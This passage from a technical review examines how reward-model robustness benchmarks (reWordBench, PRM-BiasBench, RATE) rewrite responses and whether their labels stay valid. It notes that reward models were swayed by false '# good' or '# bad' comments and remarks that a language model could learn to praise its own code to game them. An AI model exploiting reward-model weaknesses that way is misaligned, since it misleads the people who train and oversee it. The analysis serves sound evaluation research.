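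Some transformations use the label to decide how to edit each response. For example, one marks the chosen program as bad and the rejected program as good. The argument from equal harm can't support these edits. They preserve the ranking only if the original gap in quality is too large for the edit to close, as it may be when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

### Which edits could change the better response

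The table gives the range of accuracy drops across the ten models for edits that carry different risks. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Edit | How quality could change | Accuracy drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the answer formats in a maths pair | Very little, since the right answer stays right | −1 to 23 |
| Add the other response's code after the end of each program | Both gain useless code but run as before | 17 to 78 |
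| Add "# bad" to every line of both programs | The comment is false for the chosen program and true for the rejected one | −22 to 20 |
| Add "# bad" to the chosen program and "# good" to the rejected one | The comments contradict the code in both | 35 to 86 |
| Put the chosen response above the prompt, to be ignored | The chosen response now repeats text that the user dismissed | 3 to 43 |
| Delete one word | An essential word may go | −1 to 4 |
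| Paraphrase | Errors, lost clarity or a broken instruction | 8 to 16 for at least seven models |

Swapping answer formats is the safest of the demanding tests. In the maths part of RewardBench, the chosen response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected response puts it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore learn to prefer boxes and rank these pairs correctly without following the maths. To test this, the researchers put the right answer under the heading and the wrong one in the box. In one pair, the correct angle is 76 degrees and the rejected response says 90. Changing the layout doesn't affect which answer is correct, so the original label still applies.

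Appending the other response's code is nearly as safe. The programs all end with a return statement, and Python does not run the code after it, so the chosen program still works and the rejected one still doesn't, although both are now untidy.

The "# bad" comments are more open to dispute. Python ignores them, so a correct program still works, but the edit clearly changes more than the surface. A person who asks for a program also reads it, and may throw it away if the response calls every line bad. One could argue that the response deserves a lower score because it now makes a false claim. But when the task is to write code that works, the stronger view seems to be that a working program with silly comments is still more useful than a broken one, since anyone can delete the comments.

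In the two comment tests, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 points when both programs carried "# bad", but by about 59 points when the labels differed. With differing labels, eight of the ten models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. The presence of comments did little harm on average, but differences in whether they praised or condemned the code swayed the models' rankings. This is a serious weakness in a reward model used for training, since a language model could learn to praise its own code.

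The average drop of 2 points also hides large changes. With "# bad" on both programs, one model's accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. This rise counts as a negative drop and so lowers the average, even though the comment changed the model's verdict on at least a fifth of the pairs.

Placing the chosen response above the prompt creates a different problem, because the response then repeats text that the user has just dismissed. The altered prompt contains "Dolphin and shark", an instruction to ignore it, and a request for two ocean animals. The chosen response is still correct, but a judge could reasonably mark it down for repetition, and the rejected response doesn't have this problem.

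reWordBench applies typos, paraphrases, translations and word deletion only outside maths and code. Typos would be worse in maths than in conversation, because swapping two digits turns 76 into 67. The exclusion reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because chat responses can also contain dates and quantities.

Paraphrase and back-translation are not guaranteed to preserve meaning. In one reWordBench example, back-translation turns the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "It names two animal species that live in the ocean." The new prompt doesn't ask for anything, so there is no longer a reason to prefer the response with two animals, but the test still counts that response as the right choice.

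### A similarity threshold and an unspecified manual check

For back-translation, back-transcription and word deletion, the researchers required the new text to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder. If a text fell short, they generated another, and after ten failures they left the pair unchanged and excluded it from the results. This check removes texts that have become gibberish or changed subject, but it can't show that a response is still as good as the original. It can even miss a reversal of meaning, because the encoder can score opposite opinions far above 0.7, as the tests of word-swap attacks showed.

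Wu and colleagues set no similarity threshold for the paraphrases. They acknowledge that texts written by models are not strictly guaranteed to have equivalent meaning, and report "some small-scale manual checks" in which they found the texts reasonable. In the published version, they add that they manually examined the transformed inputs. They don't state in either version how many texts they read, how many they rejected, or what counted as reasonable.

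Those details determine how much the check can show. If someone reads 20 random paraphrases and finds no bad ones, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. With 100 paraphrases, the limit falls to 3%. Razin and colleagues read only 40 of theirs, but they reported the number and described the one failure, so readers can do this calculation. "Reasonable" is also vague, and it doesn't make clear whether anyone compared the paraphrased responses with their prompts.

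Reading examples also catches mistakes that no similarity score would find. One transformation encodes the prompt by shifting each letter two places in the alphabet. The explanation that accompanies the encoded prompt, as printed in the paper, wrongly describes a shift of 13 places, apparently left over from a similar transformation. It includes a sample sentence with the correct shift, so a careful reader could work out the rule. But if the reward models received this wording, part of the drop of 7 to 73 points may come from the misleading explanation.

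The researchers also defend the naturalistic transformations on the grounds that they "reflect realistic challenges" for reward models, even though they may not fully preserve meaning. People dictate requests, programs misread scanned letters, and everyone makes typos, so a reward model that fails on such inputs will fail in use, whatever the cause.

This is a good reason to include noisy inputs, but it doesn't show which response should be preferred. If speech recognition turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", the input may be realistic but the old label may still be wrong, so someone would have to judge the noisy pair again. The noise is also more realistic in prompts than in responses. In RLHF, a person may type or dictate the prompt, but a language model writes the responses, and it would rarely misspell 30% of its words. Adding noise only to the prompt would match RLHF more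 closely and leave the responses intact.

### What the drops show even if the paraphrases are bad

The researchers also trained their own reward model on rated conversations from HelpSteer2, a public dataset, and reported its drop under paraphrase separately. RewardBench has four parts: ordinary chat, chat pairs with subtle differences ("Chat Hard"), safety, and reasoning (maths and code).

| Part of RewardBench | Drop under paraphrase | Drop under other transformations | Drop under all |
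|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Chat Hard | 6.6 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 21.9 | 20.7 |

If the researchers discarded every paraphrase as invalid, the overall drop in Chat would rise from 15.3 to 15.9 points and the drop in Safety would fall by 0.1. The overall results hardly depend on paraphrases because they are one transformation among many and mostly a mild one. The "other" column, however, combines quotation marks with back-translation, typos and deliberately misleading comments, so it doesn't measure the effect of harmless edits. Its values depend on how many of each type the researchers chose to include.

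The paper doesn't explain where the 4.9 points for paraphrases in Reasoning come from. Its list of transformations excludes maths and code from paraphrasing, but Reasoning consists entirely of maths and code.

Swapping the maths formats gives much firmer evidence, which doesn't depend on the quality of paraphrases elsewhere in the benchmark. The old labels still apply after the swap, so a verdict that changes from right to wrong is a real error. The reward models also tended to score the right answer lower when it lost its box and the wrong answer higher when it gained one.

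It would still be a mistake to read the fall from 95% to 73% as the typical cost of an unfamiliar format. It is the worst result among the ten models, whose average drop was about 10 points. One model's accuracy even rose by a point. The exchange also replaces a helpful clue with a misleading one. Suppose that the format alone decides a share $f$ of the pairs, and that on the rest the model follows the maths and is right with probability $c$. Its accuracy is then

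$$f + (1-f)c \quad \text{with the original formats, and} \quad (1-f)c \quad \text{after the exchange.}$$

The drop is exactly $f$, or about 23% of the pairs for the worst model. If both responses used the same format, the model would guess on those pairs and get half right. Its accuracy would be $f/2 + (1-f)c$, or about 84%, halfway between the two measured figures. On this simple account, the original 95% is about 11 points too high because the format indicated the right answer, and the 73% is about 11 points too low because it indicated the wrong one.

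The appended code supports the same conclusion about surface features, since it lowered accuracy by at least 17 points in all ten models even though the chosen programs still worked. The two tests show that leading reward models of late 2024 relied on features other than correctness, at least in maths and Python. They don't show how much of the paraphrase drop in Chat is also a fault, because a model can be right to give a muddled paraphrase a lower score.

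That question matters most for Safety, the only part where paraphrasing did more damage than the other transformations. Many of its pairs contrast a polite refusal with a harmful answer. If Llama-3-70B refused to paraphrase some of the harmful answers, its refusal might have become the new "rejected" response, leaving the pair with two refusals and no clear winner. The paper gives no count of such cases. They probably can't explain most of the 11.8-point loss, because pairs of refusals would lower any reward model's accuracy, and another model that the researchers trained lost only 2.4 points on Safety paraphrases.

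### Training a reward model to ignore rewording

That other model comes from the second half of the paper, which tries to make reward models more robust. The researchers had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response $y$ in the training data, giving $\tilde{y}$. Ordinary training on this dataset penalises the gap between the model's score and the rating $s$ in the data. The researchers added a second penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

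$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

The number $\alpha$ controls the strength of the second penalty, and the researchers set it to 10. Suppose a response has a rating of 4, and the model scores it 4 and its paraphrase 3.5. The first term is 0 and the second is $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$, so training pushes the two scores together. Adding a penalty to discourage unwanted behaviour is called regularisation. For comparison, the researchers also tried data augmentation, in which the paraphrase becomes an extra training example with the same rating as the original.

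Both methods assume that the paraphrase is as good as the original. If the paraphrase in the example has lost a necessary step and deserves 3.5, the model's score was correct and the penalty trains the model to give a wrong one. A bad paraphrase adds one false error to the results of a test, but in training it can change how the model scores other responses with the same defect.

A simplified calculation shows how much a strong penalty could matter. Let a certain defect, such as a missing step, deserve a deduction of $d$ points, and let the model learn to deduct $w$. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training responses have the defect and a suitably lower rating, and that paraphrasing introduces it into a share $p$ of the others. If nothing else affects $w$, training minimises

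$$q(w-d)^2 + \alpha p\, w^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{q}{q + \alpha p}\, d.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the model learns half of the proper deduction even if the defect is ten times as common in the rated responses as in the bad paraphrases. If the defect is equally common in both, the model learns one eleventh of the deduction. With data augmentation, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, the model learns about nine tenths in the first case and half in the second. A real reward model doesn't learn each defect separately, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that paraphrases need more checking as the penalty gets stronger.

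Regularisation reduced the accuracy drops in all four parts of RewardBench, but a drop also shrinks if the model gets worse on the original pairs.

| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy on original pairs, standard → regularised | Accuracy on perturbed pairs, standard → regularised | Drop, standard → regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
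| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

In Chat Hard, the researchers say their method cut the drop in accuracy roughly in half, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. In Safety, the regularised model had a smaller drop but was less accurate on both the original and perturbed pairs, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the model is better. In Chat and Reasoning, most of the reduction came from higher accuracy on the perturbed pairs.

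Wu and colleagues recognise that a robust model can be a poor one, and they treat accuracy on perturbed pairs as the better guide to quality. In their view, models may do well on the original pairs by exploiting accidental clues such as the boxed answers. A model could lose accuracy on the original pairs because it stopped relying on such clues, which wouldn't make it any worse at judging quality, or because it learned to overlook real defects. The published accuracies don't show which explanation is correct, but new human ratings of the pairs on which the models disagree could.

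Robustness and accuracy also did not always go together in tests of models that score a robot's actions against a written instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that some of these models gave steady scores when the instruction was paraphrased but were systematically wrong, while others were accurate on average but changed their verdicts with the wording.

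The best evidence for regularisation comes from a transformation that leaves the responses untouched. When the researchers placed the chosen response above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, the accuracy of the model trained without regularisation fell from 85.5% to 28.2%. With $\alpha = 20$, it fell only from 80.2% to 72.0%. Because no responses were rewritten, the improvement can't come from ignoring defects in rewrites. Regularisation seems to have made the model less sensitive to distractions in general, though it lowered accuracy on the original pairs by about 5 points.

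The results for paraphrases themselves are mixed. In Chat, the drop shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4 with regularisation. In Chat Hard, it was 6.6 points for the standard model, 6.8 with data augmentation and 6.4 with regularisation. Invalid paraphrases could explain why the Chat Hard drop barely changed, since they would count against all three models. They could also be more common there, because a small change can easily alter which of two subtly different responses is better. Alternatively, the training may have failed to fix a real fault. Reading the Chat Hard paraphrases would be the quickest way to find out.

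The researchers then tested whether the regularised model was more useful for choosing responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, preferred the regularised model's choice in up to 59% of cases. Because LLM judges often favour longer responses, the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs of nearly equal length. In a third setting, they trained the language model on the selected responses. The regularised model's win rates in these three settings were 58%, 57% and 52% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but 50%, 54% and 47% with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

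These figures each come from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is about 6 to 10 points, and most of them are consistent with no difference. The Qwen results deserve more weight because Llama-3-70B also wrote the paraphrases used in training, and a reward model trained on those paraphrases might learn some of Llama's preferences.

### A second version of the benchmark

Other researchers have used reWordBench to compare training methods, but not always with the same texts. For *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the benchmark from its published description, on its creators' advice, because its data were not yet public. They used GPT-4o for the paraphrases and back-translations, and other OpenAI models for the speech transformations. Their account mentions similarity filters but no human check of the new texts. They report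 results for 23 transformations.

The two versions therefore follow the same procedure but contain different paraphrases, and perhaps different numbers of invalid ones, so drops measured on them aren't directly comparable. Comparisons within the rebuilt version are more reliable because every model is tested on the same texts. On that version, the researchers' method, Crome, beat two other training methods on 21 of the 23 transformations. In one set of experiments, average accuracy on the perturbed pairs was 60.0% with ordinary training and 72.7% with Crome. Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs also rose, from 81.2% to 87.8%, so greater robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy on the original pairs.

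Srivastava and colleagues also point out a weakness in training on paraphrases, which is that a rewrite meant to change only style may accidentally change the content that determines quality. Their main alternative is to take two responses to one question, attach both unchanged to an unrelated question, and train the reward model to treat them as equal. For example, a good and a bad explanation of tides are equally useless to someone who asked how to bake bread. The model learns not to reward length or polish in an irrelevant answer, and nobody has to check whether a paraphrase kept the original's quality.

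In their experiments, this approach gave the best average on the original RewardBench pairs, but a different variant did best on the rebuilt reWordBench. That variant rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its own style, and trains the model to treat the rewrite and the chosen response as equal. It depends on accurate rewriting, and the researchers say the match in content was imperfect.

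## PRM-BiasBench: filtering rewrites of mathematical reasoning

PRM-BiasBench consists of maths solutions that a language model has reworded or corrupted, whereas Wu and colleagues paraphrased only responses outside maths and code. The new versions were filtered before any results were counted. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that supposedly harmless rewording moved the average score by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while corrupting the reasoning often failed to lower the score. The filter is more careful than those in earlier tests, but part of it depends on the scores of the models under test, which affects how far the results can be trusted.

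### Scoring a solution step by step

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the finished response. Developers use PRMs to guide a language model's search for a solution and to train it. For a question $q$ and steps $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the PRM gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ after reading the question and the steps up to that point. The tester then has to combine these into one score for the solution. For one of their two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Tiwari and colleagues use the lowest:

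$$R = \min(r_1, \dots, r_k).$$

The other model is Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. The result for each altered solution is the change in reward, $\Delta R$, the score after the edit minus the score before it. Each altered solution is compared only with its original, so the rewrites have to preserve quality.

What counts as quality depends on what the score means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the solution so far will lead to a correct final answer. A clearer explanation can't make a correct step more correct, but it might help whoever continues the solution. A small rise in score could therefore be an error for the first kind of PRM but reasonable for the second.

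It is easier to tell whether two versions are equivalent in mathematics, because a checker can compare their operations, results and conclusions. Comparing only the final answers isn't enough, since a rewrite could break or repair a step and still end with the same number. *ProcessBench* (2024), the collection of solutions that Tiwari and colleagues altered, includes experts' marks showing where each solution first goes wrong. Between 3.5% and 51.8% of its solutions with correct final answers contain a faulty step, depending on the subset, and the share tends to be higher for harder problems.

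### From GPT-4o to a human reviewer

The researchers had GPT-4o write the altered solutions. They then gave each reworded solution back to GPT-4o along with the original and asked it to confirm three things:

1. Both versions do the same calculations and get the same results.
2. The reasoning still arrives at the original conclusion.
3. Nothing but the phrasing is different.

They discarded any rewrite that failed the check, which was more demanding than the one Razin and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini only had to say whether two responses had similar meaning. For deliberate corruptions, GPT-4o checked that the intended error, such as a false assumption or a mismatched number, was present.

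Human reviewers then inspected every pair whose reward had changed by more than 0.5 in either direction. They checked that the edit was of the intended type, looked for generation artifacts and settled ambiguous cases. They removed any pair in which something other than the intended edit could explain the change in reward. In describing this procedure, the researchers don't report how many pairs GPT-4o rejected or how many pairs the reviewers read and removed.

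### Is more or less explanation neutral?

The benchmark has four kinds of supposedly harmless edit: rephrasing, adding words, cutting words and reordering within a step. In the paper's rephrasing example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together", and the sum stays 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. In the original version of the reordering example, Josh has two apples, gets two more and so has four. The new version keeps all of this information but puts the conclusion, that he has four apples, before the reason.

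The example of added words contains a mathematical error. The original step divides both sides of an equation by 4, writes 8x/4 = 12/4, and concludes that x = 3, when the correct value is 1.5. The longer version repeats the mistake, with the added wording that the equation "simplifies directly to x = 3". The rewrite is still valid because its operations and results match the original's. An equivalence check therefore doesn't establish that either version is correct, and a PRM that scored both at 0.95 would pass the robustness test even though both scores were wrong.

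Researchers disagree about whether padding should affect the score. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) count redundant steps as a fault that a PRM should detect. On that part of their benchmark, people scored 80.2, the Qwen model 49.0 and a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model 56.4. The two benchmarks test slightly different things, since a wordier step differs from an unnecessary one. Still, indifference to extra text is a strength in PRM-BiasBench and close to a weakness in PRMBench. Padding shouldn't affect a score meant to measure only whether the steps are correct, but some penalty seems reasonable if developers use the score to train a model whose solutions people will read.

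Cutting words is riskier. The paper's example harmlessly trims "can be expressed as" from a sentence about the height of a beanstalk. But suppose a step reads "Since x is not zero, divide both sides by x", and the shorter version reads "Divide both sides by x". The operation, result and conclusion are unchanged, but the condition that makes the step valid is missing. A checker could easily miss the omission. In tests of flawed reasoning, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing premises were harder for both people and language models to spot than contradictions or fabrications.

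### What happened to the rewards

The table gives the average change in reward, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
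| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The edits in the first four rows are meant to preserve meaning and those in the last four to alter it. An average near zero could hide large moves in both directions, so the standard deviations matter. Together with the averages, they put a ceiling on the share of pairs that moved by more than 0.5, whatever the shape of the distribution:

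$$\text{share} \le \frac{\text{mean}^2 + \text{s.d.}^2}{0.5^2}.$$

This gives 0.4% for the Qwen model's rephrasings and about 3% for its reorderings, the worst of the eight cases. Large swings were therefore rare among the rewordings that passed the filter.

All eight averages for the rewordings are slightly negative. GPT-4o may have made the solutions a little worse, but chance could also explain the drop. The Qwen model's scores fell by an average of 0.85 when the numbers in the question changed, so the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the rewordings started from similar solutions, their scores had much more room to fall than to rise, and random variation alone would produce a small negative average.

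Using the lowest step score as the solution's score also hides some changes. Suppose four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.92, so the solution scores 0.60. If a clumsy rewrite lowers the first step's score to 0.70 and doesn't change the others, the solution still scores 0.60. An unchanged solution score therefore doesn't show that the new wording had no effect on the PRM's step scores.

The results for corrupted reasoning also need care. It isn't obvious what score a solution should get when there is no question, so the Qwen model's drop of only 0.07 in that row isn't clearly a failure. The paper also contradicts itself about false assumptions. According to one caption, the Qwen model misses them, but its reported average drop is 0.78, far larger than Skywork's 0.15. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the false-assumption row is a poor basis for comparing the two models.

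### When the generator checks its own work

Because GPT-4o both generates and checks the rewrites, it may miss its own errors. The best evidence for this comes from a different task. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

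*Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests the checking of individual proof steps, provides some evidence from mathematics as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 called nearly everything correct, whoever had written it.

These findings probably overstate the danger for PRM-BiasBench. Judging whether an answer is true can require solving the problem again, while comparing two versions of a step mostly requires careful reading. If GPT-4o miscopied a 6 as a 9, it would have a good chance of noticing when shown both texts. *VeriHarness* (2026) makes the related point that a model can catch its own errors when given finished work and a specific claim to test, although it still misses errors in claims that nobody examines.

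Errors of judgment are more worrying. If GPT-4o treats "since x is not zero" as a matter of style, it may drop the phrase when rewriting and approve the omission when checking, because it applies the same standard both times. A checker from a different model family, as used in some audits of LLM judges, might apply a different standard. However, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant advantage over a fresh session of the same model in a small experiment on code and documents.

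To find out how often this happens, people would have to read a sample of the approved rewrites, chosen independently of the scores. Song, Su and colleagues ran a similar check for *PRMBench*, where GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions. Volunteers read 10% of the cases and judged just over 92% of the edits correct. The remaining 8% or so suggests that GPT-4o's edits to mathematics are not reliable enough to use without human review, but it can't serve as an estimate for PRM-BiasBench because inserting an error is a different task from rewording a step.

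### Reviewing only the large changes

Tiwari and colleagues' human reviewers read a reworded solution only if its reward had moved by more than 0.5. Suppose GPT-4o has approved 1,000 rewordings, of which 900 are valid and 100 are not. The reward moves by more than 0.5 for 45 of the valid ones, which are real failures of the PRM, and for 60 of the invalid ones, which are false alarms. The reviewers read these 105 and correctly remove the 60. The other 40 invalid rewordings stay in the benchmark because their rewards moved too little for the reviewers to see them.

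| Treatment of the 1,000 rewordings | Large changes | Pairs kept | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 105 | 1,000 | 10.5% |
| Review of large changes only | 45 | 940 | 4.8% |
| Removal of every invalid pair | 45 | 900 | 5.0% |
| Review of large changes, with 15 valid pairs removed by mistake | 30 | 925 | 3.2% |

The review removes false alarms, as it should, and in this example brings the result much closer to the truth. But it overcorrects, making the PRM look more robust than it is. The 40 surviving pairs count as evidence of robustness, even though in some of them the rewrite damaged the solution and the PRM failed to detect it. This bias is small here but would grow if more of the rewrites were invalid.

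The reviewers could introduce a larger bias. They know that each pair was selected because the reward moved sharply, and their task is to look for some other reason for the change. With enough effort, a reader can find something odd about almost any rewrite. The last row of the table shows the effect if reviewers wrongly excuse a third of the real failures.

For corrupted solutions, the same rule can make the PRM look worse than it is. The reward should fall sharply, so a steady score looks like a failure. One example in the paper adds the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20. If the problem already implied this, the added sentence would be redundant and a steady score would be correct. GPT-4o would still find the added assumption and approve the pair, and no person would read it because the reward hadn't moved. The pair would then count as a corruption that the PRM missed.

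Both biases favour the paper's main finding, that PRMs are robust to changes of style but fail to detect faulty logic, though they are unlikely to explain all of it. For the Qwen model, altering the numbers changed the reward by 0.85 and rephrasing changed it by 0.01, and no plausible number of misclassified pairs would explain that difference. The biases could more easily explain why inserting false assumptions changed Skywork's reward by only −0.15 on average, since a modest share of harmless insertions would pull that average towards zero.

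Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when they tested PRMs in *EST-PRM*. Three annotators read 500 altered solutions without knowing the scores or the type of edit. They rejected 3.6% of those with added restatements, 11.3% of those with reordered steps and 1.1% of those with added phrases such as "clearly". Moving whole steps is riskier than reordering within a step, because a step may then use a quantity before the solution has defined it. These rates include invalid edits that left the score unchanged, but they don't carry over to GPT-4o's rewording because the edits were made largely from templates.

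### Comparing the results with other tests

Shihab and colleagues also found less stable scores. When they added restatements, the Qwen model's score rose by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. Much of the apparent conflict with PRM-BiasBench may come from how the two groups measured. Half of the *EST-PRM* solutions contained planted errors, and on a solution that scores 0.2, a rise of just over 0.02 exceeds 10%. Shihab and colleagues also averaged the step scores. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes the total by

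$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r),$$

provided the original steps keep their scores. Take a faulty solution with eight steps that average 0.5, and add two harmless restatements that score 0.9. The average rises by 0.08, or 16%. The lowest step score wouldn't rise at all. The same PRM, giving the same scores to every step, can look fragile under one rule and stable under the other.

The contrast with reWordBench, where paraphrases without a similarity filter lowered most models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points, is even harder to interpret, because the filter is not the only difference. The models in reWordBench scored whole responses, mostly to open-ended requests, and accuracy was how often they gave the better of two responses the higher score. A fall of 0.04 in reward can reverse the ranking of two solutions that score 0.92 and 0.90, but not of two that score 0.9 and 0.3. Mathematical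 steps may also be easier to reword safely than chat responses. Any of these differences could produce a gap even if the filter had no effect.

Tiwari and colleagues could measure the filter's effect directly by reporting the reward changes for all the rewrites, including those they discarded. Medical researchers have faced a similar choice when a new test disagrees with an established one. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reported further tests on the samples where the two had disagreed, but left the original accuracy figures unchanged. If PRM-BiasBench likewise reported results from before and after filtering, readers could see how many apparent failures the reviewers had dismissed.

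## RATE: correcting for imperfect rewrites by rewriting twice

PRM-BiasBench removes bad rewrites. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) keeps them and is designed to cancel the errors they introduce. The method, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, measures how strongly a reward model responds to one attribute of a response, such as its length or sentiment. A language model rewrites each response to change that attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The researchers compare the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that both texts contain the changes the rewriter tends to make. This can correct an average score, but it can't fix an answer that a rewrite has made wrong.

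### What a rewriter changes besides its target

The simplest way to test whether a reward model prefers positive film reviews to negative ones is to compare the average scores of the two groups. But if the positive reviews in the dataset are also longer, the difference in scores may have nothing to do with sentiment. Rewriting each review to reverse its sentiment avoids this problem if the rewriter changes only the sentiment.

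Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter and told it to change only the target attribute, but it often made other changes too, which they call off-target changes. When it shortened film reviews, it also removed stray HTML tags. When it lengthened an answer that began "Pros for ssd's", it corrected the phrase to "Pros for SSDs". If a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it, until the researchers added an instruction not to.

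The paper's sample scores show how misleading these changes can be. One test measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which shouldn't change a reward model's score. One review began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date", and GPT-4o changed this to "Picture being asked by your date". ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the study, scored the original 0.064 and the rewrite 0.096. Those two scores alone would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by 0.032, a large amount for a model whose scores in the samples run from about 0.01 to 0.19. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, as "Imagine being asked by your date", which scored 0.095. The two clean versions differ by only 0.001, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from fixing the typos.

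### The effects that RATE estimates

Let $W = 1$ if a response has the attribute and $W = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of a response that differ in this attribute and in nothing else. The average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments, is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts $X$ and their responses. The dataset contains only one of the two versions, so the rewriter has to supply the other.

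Researchers can also take this average over part of the data. The average effect on the treated (ATT) covers only responses that already have the attribute, and the average effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only those that lack it. If the attribute is length, the ATT is how much score long answers would lose on average if they were short, and the ATU is how much short answers would gain if they were long. These can differ because padding a two-line answer might raise its score a lot, while trimming a long one might barely change it. The ATE is the average of the ATT and ATU, weighted by the number of responses in each group.

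### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for the text that the rewriter returns when asked to give response $y$ the attribute value $w$. For a response that lacks the attribute, a single rewrite gives the estimate

$$r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r(x, y),$$

while RATE uses

$$r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

For a response that has the attribute, RATE removes the attribute with one rewrite, restores it with a second, and computes $r(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(x, \text{Re}(y,0))$. Whether or not the original response has the attribute, RATE subtracts the score of the version without it from the score of the version with it.

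To see why this helps, suppose a reward model gives a cleanly written negative review 5 points, adds 1 for positive sentiment and deducts 2 for typos. The true effect of positive sentiment is therefore 1 point. Suppose also that the rewriter always fixes typos.

| Original review | Original score | Score after rewrite | Score after rewriting back | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
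|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with typos | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Positive, with typos | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The single-rewrite estimate is three times the true effect for the negative review and has the wrong sign for the positive one, because it includes the effect of correcting the spelling as well as the effect of changing the sentiment. The double rewrite compares two texts that both have corrected spelling, so its estimate is correct for both reviews.

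Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two main assumptions. They divide the features of a response into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting leaves alone (such as the topic), and features $\xi$ that it may change (such as spelling and choice of words). One assumption is that the score is a sum of separate parts:

$$r = r_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + r_{\xi}(x, \xi).$$

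The other is that every rewrite draws a new $\xi$ at random from the same distribution, regardless of the direction of the rewrite and of what the text looked like before. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

$$\big[r_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}\,r_{\xi}\big] - \big[r_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}\,r_{\xi}\big] = r_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - r_{W,Z}(x,0,Z),$$

which is the effect of the attribute alone. Nobody has to list the side effects or measure them. The random error that remains shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses halve it. For any single response, the two draws of $\xi$ can still differ, and the estimate can be far off.

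The sum rules out interactions, such as a reward model that ignores sentiment in badly spelled reviews but rewards it in clean ones. For that model, RATE would find an effect that the badly spelled originals don't have, because RATE only compares texts that GPT-4o has cleaned up. That may be acceptable in RLHF, where a language model writes the responses anyway.

### When the errors do not cancel

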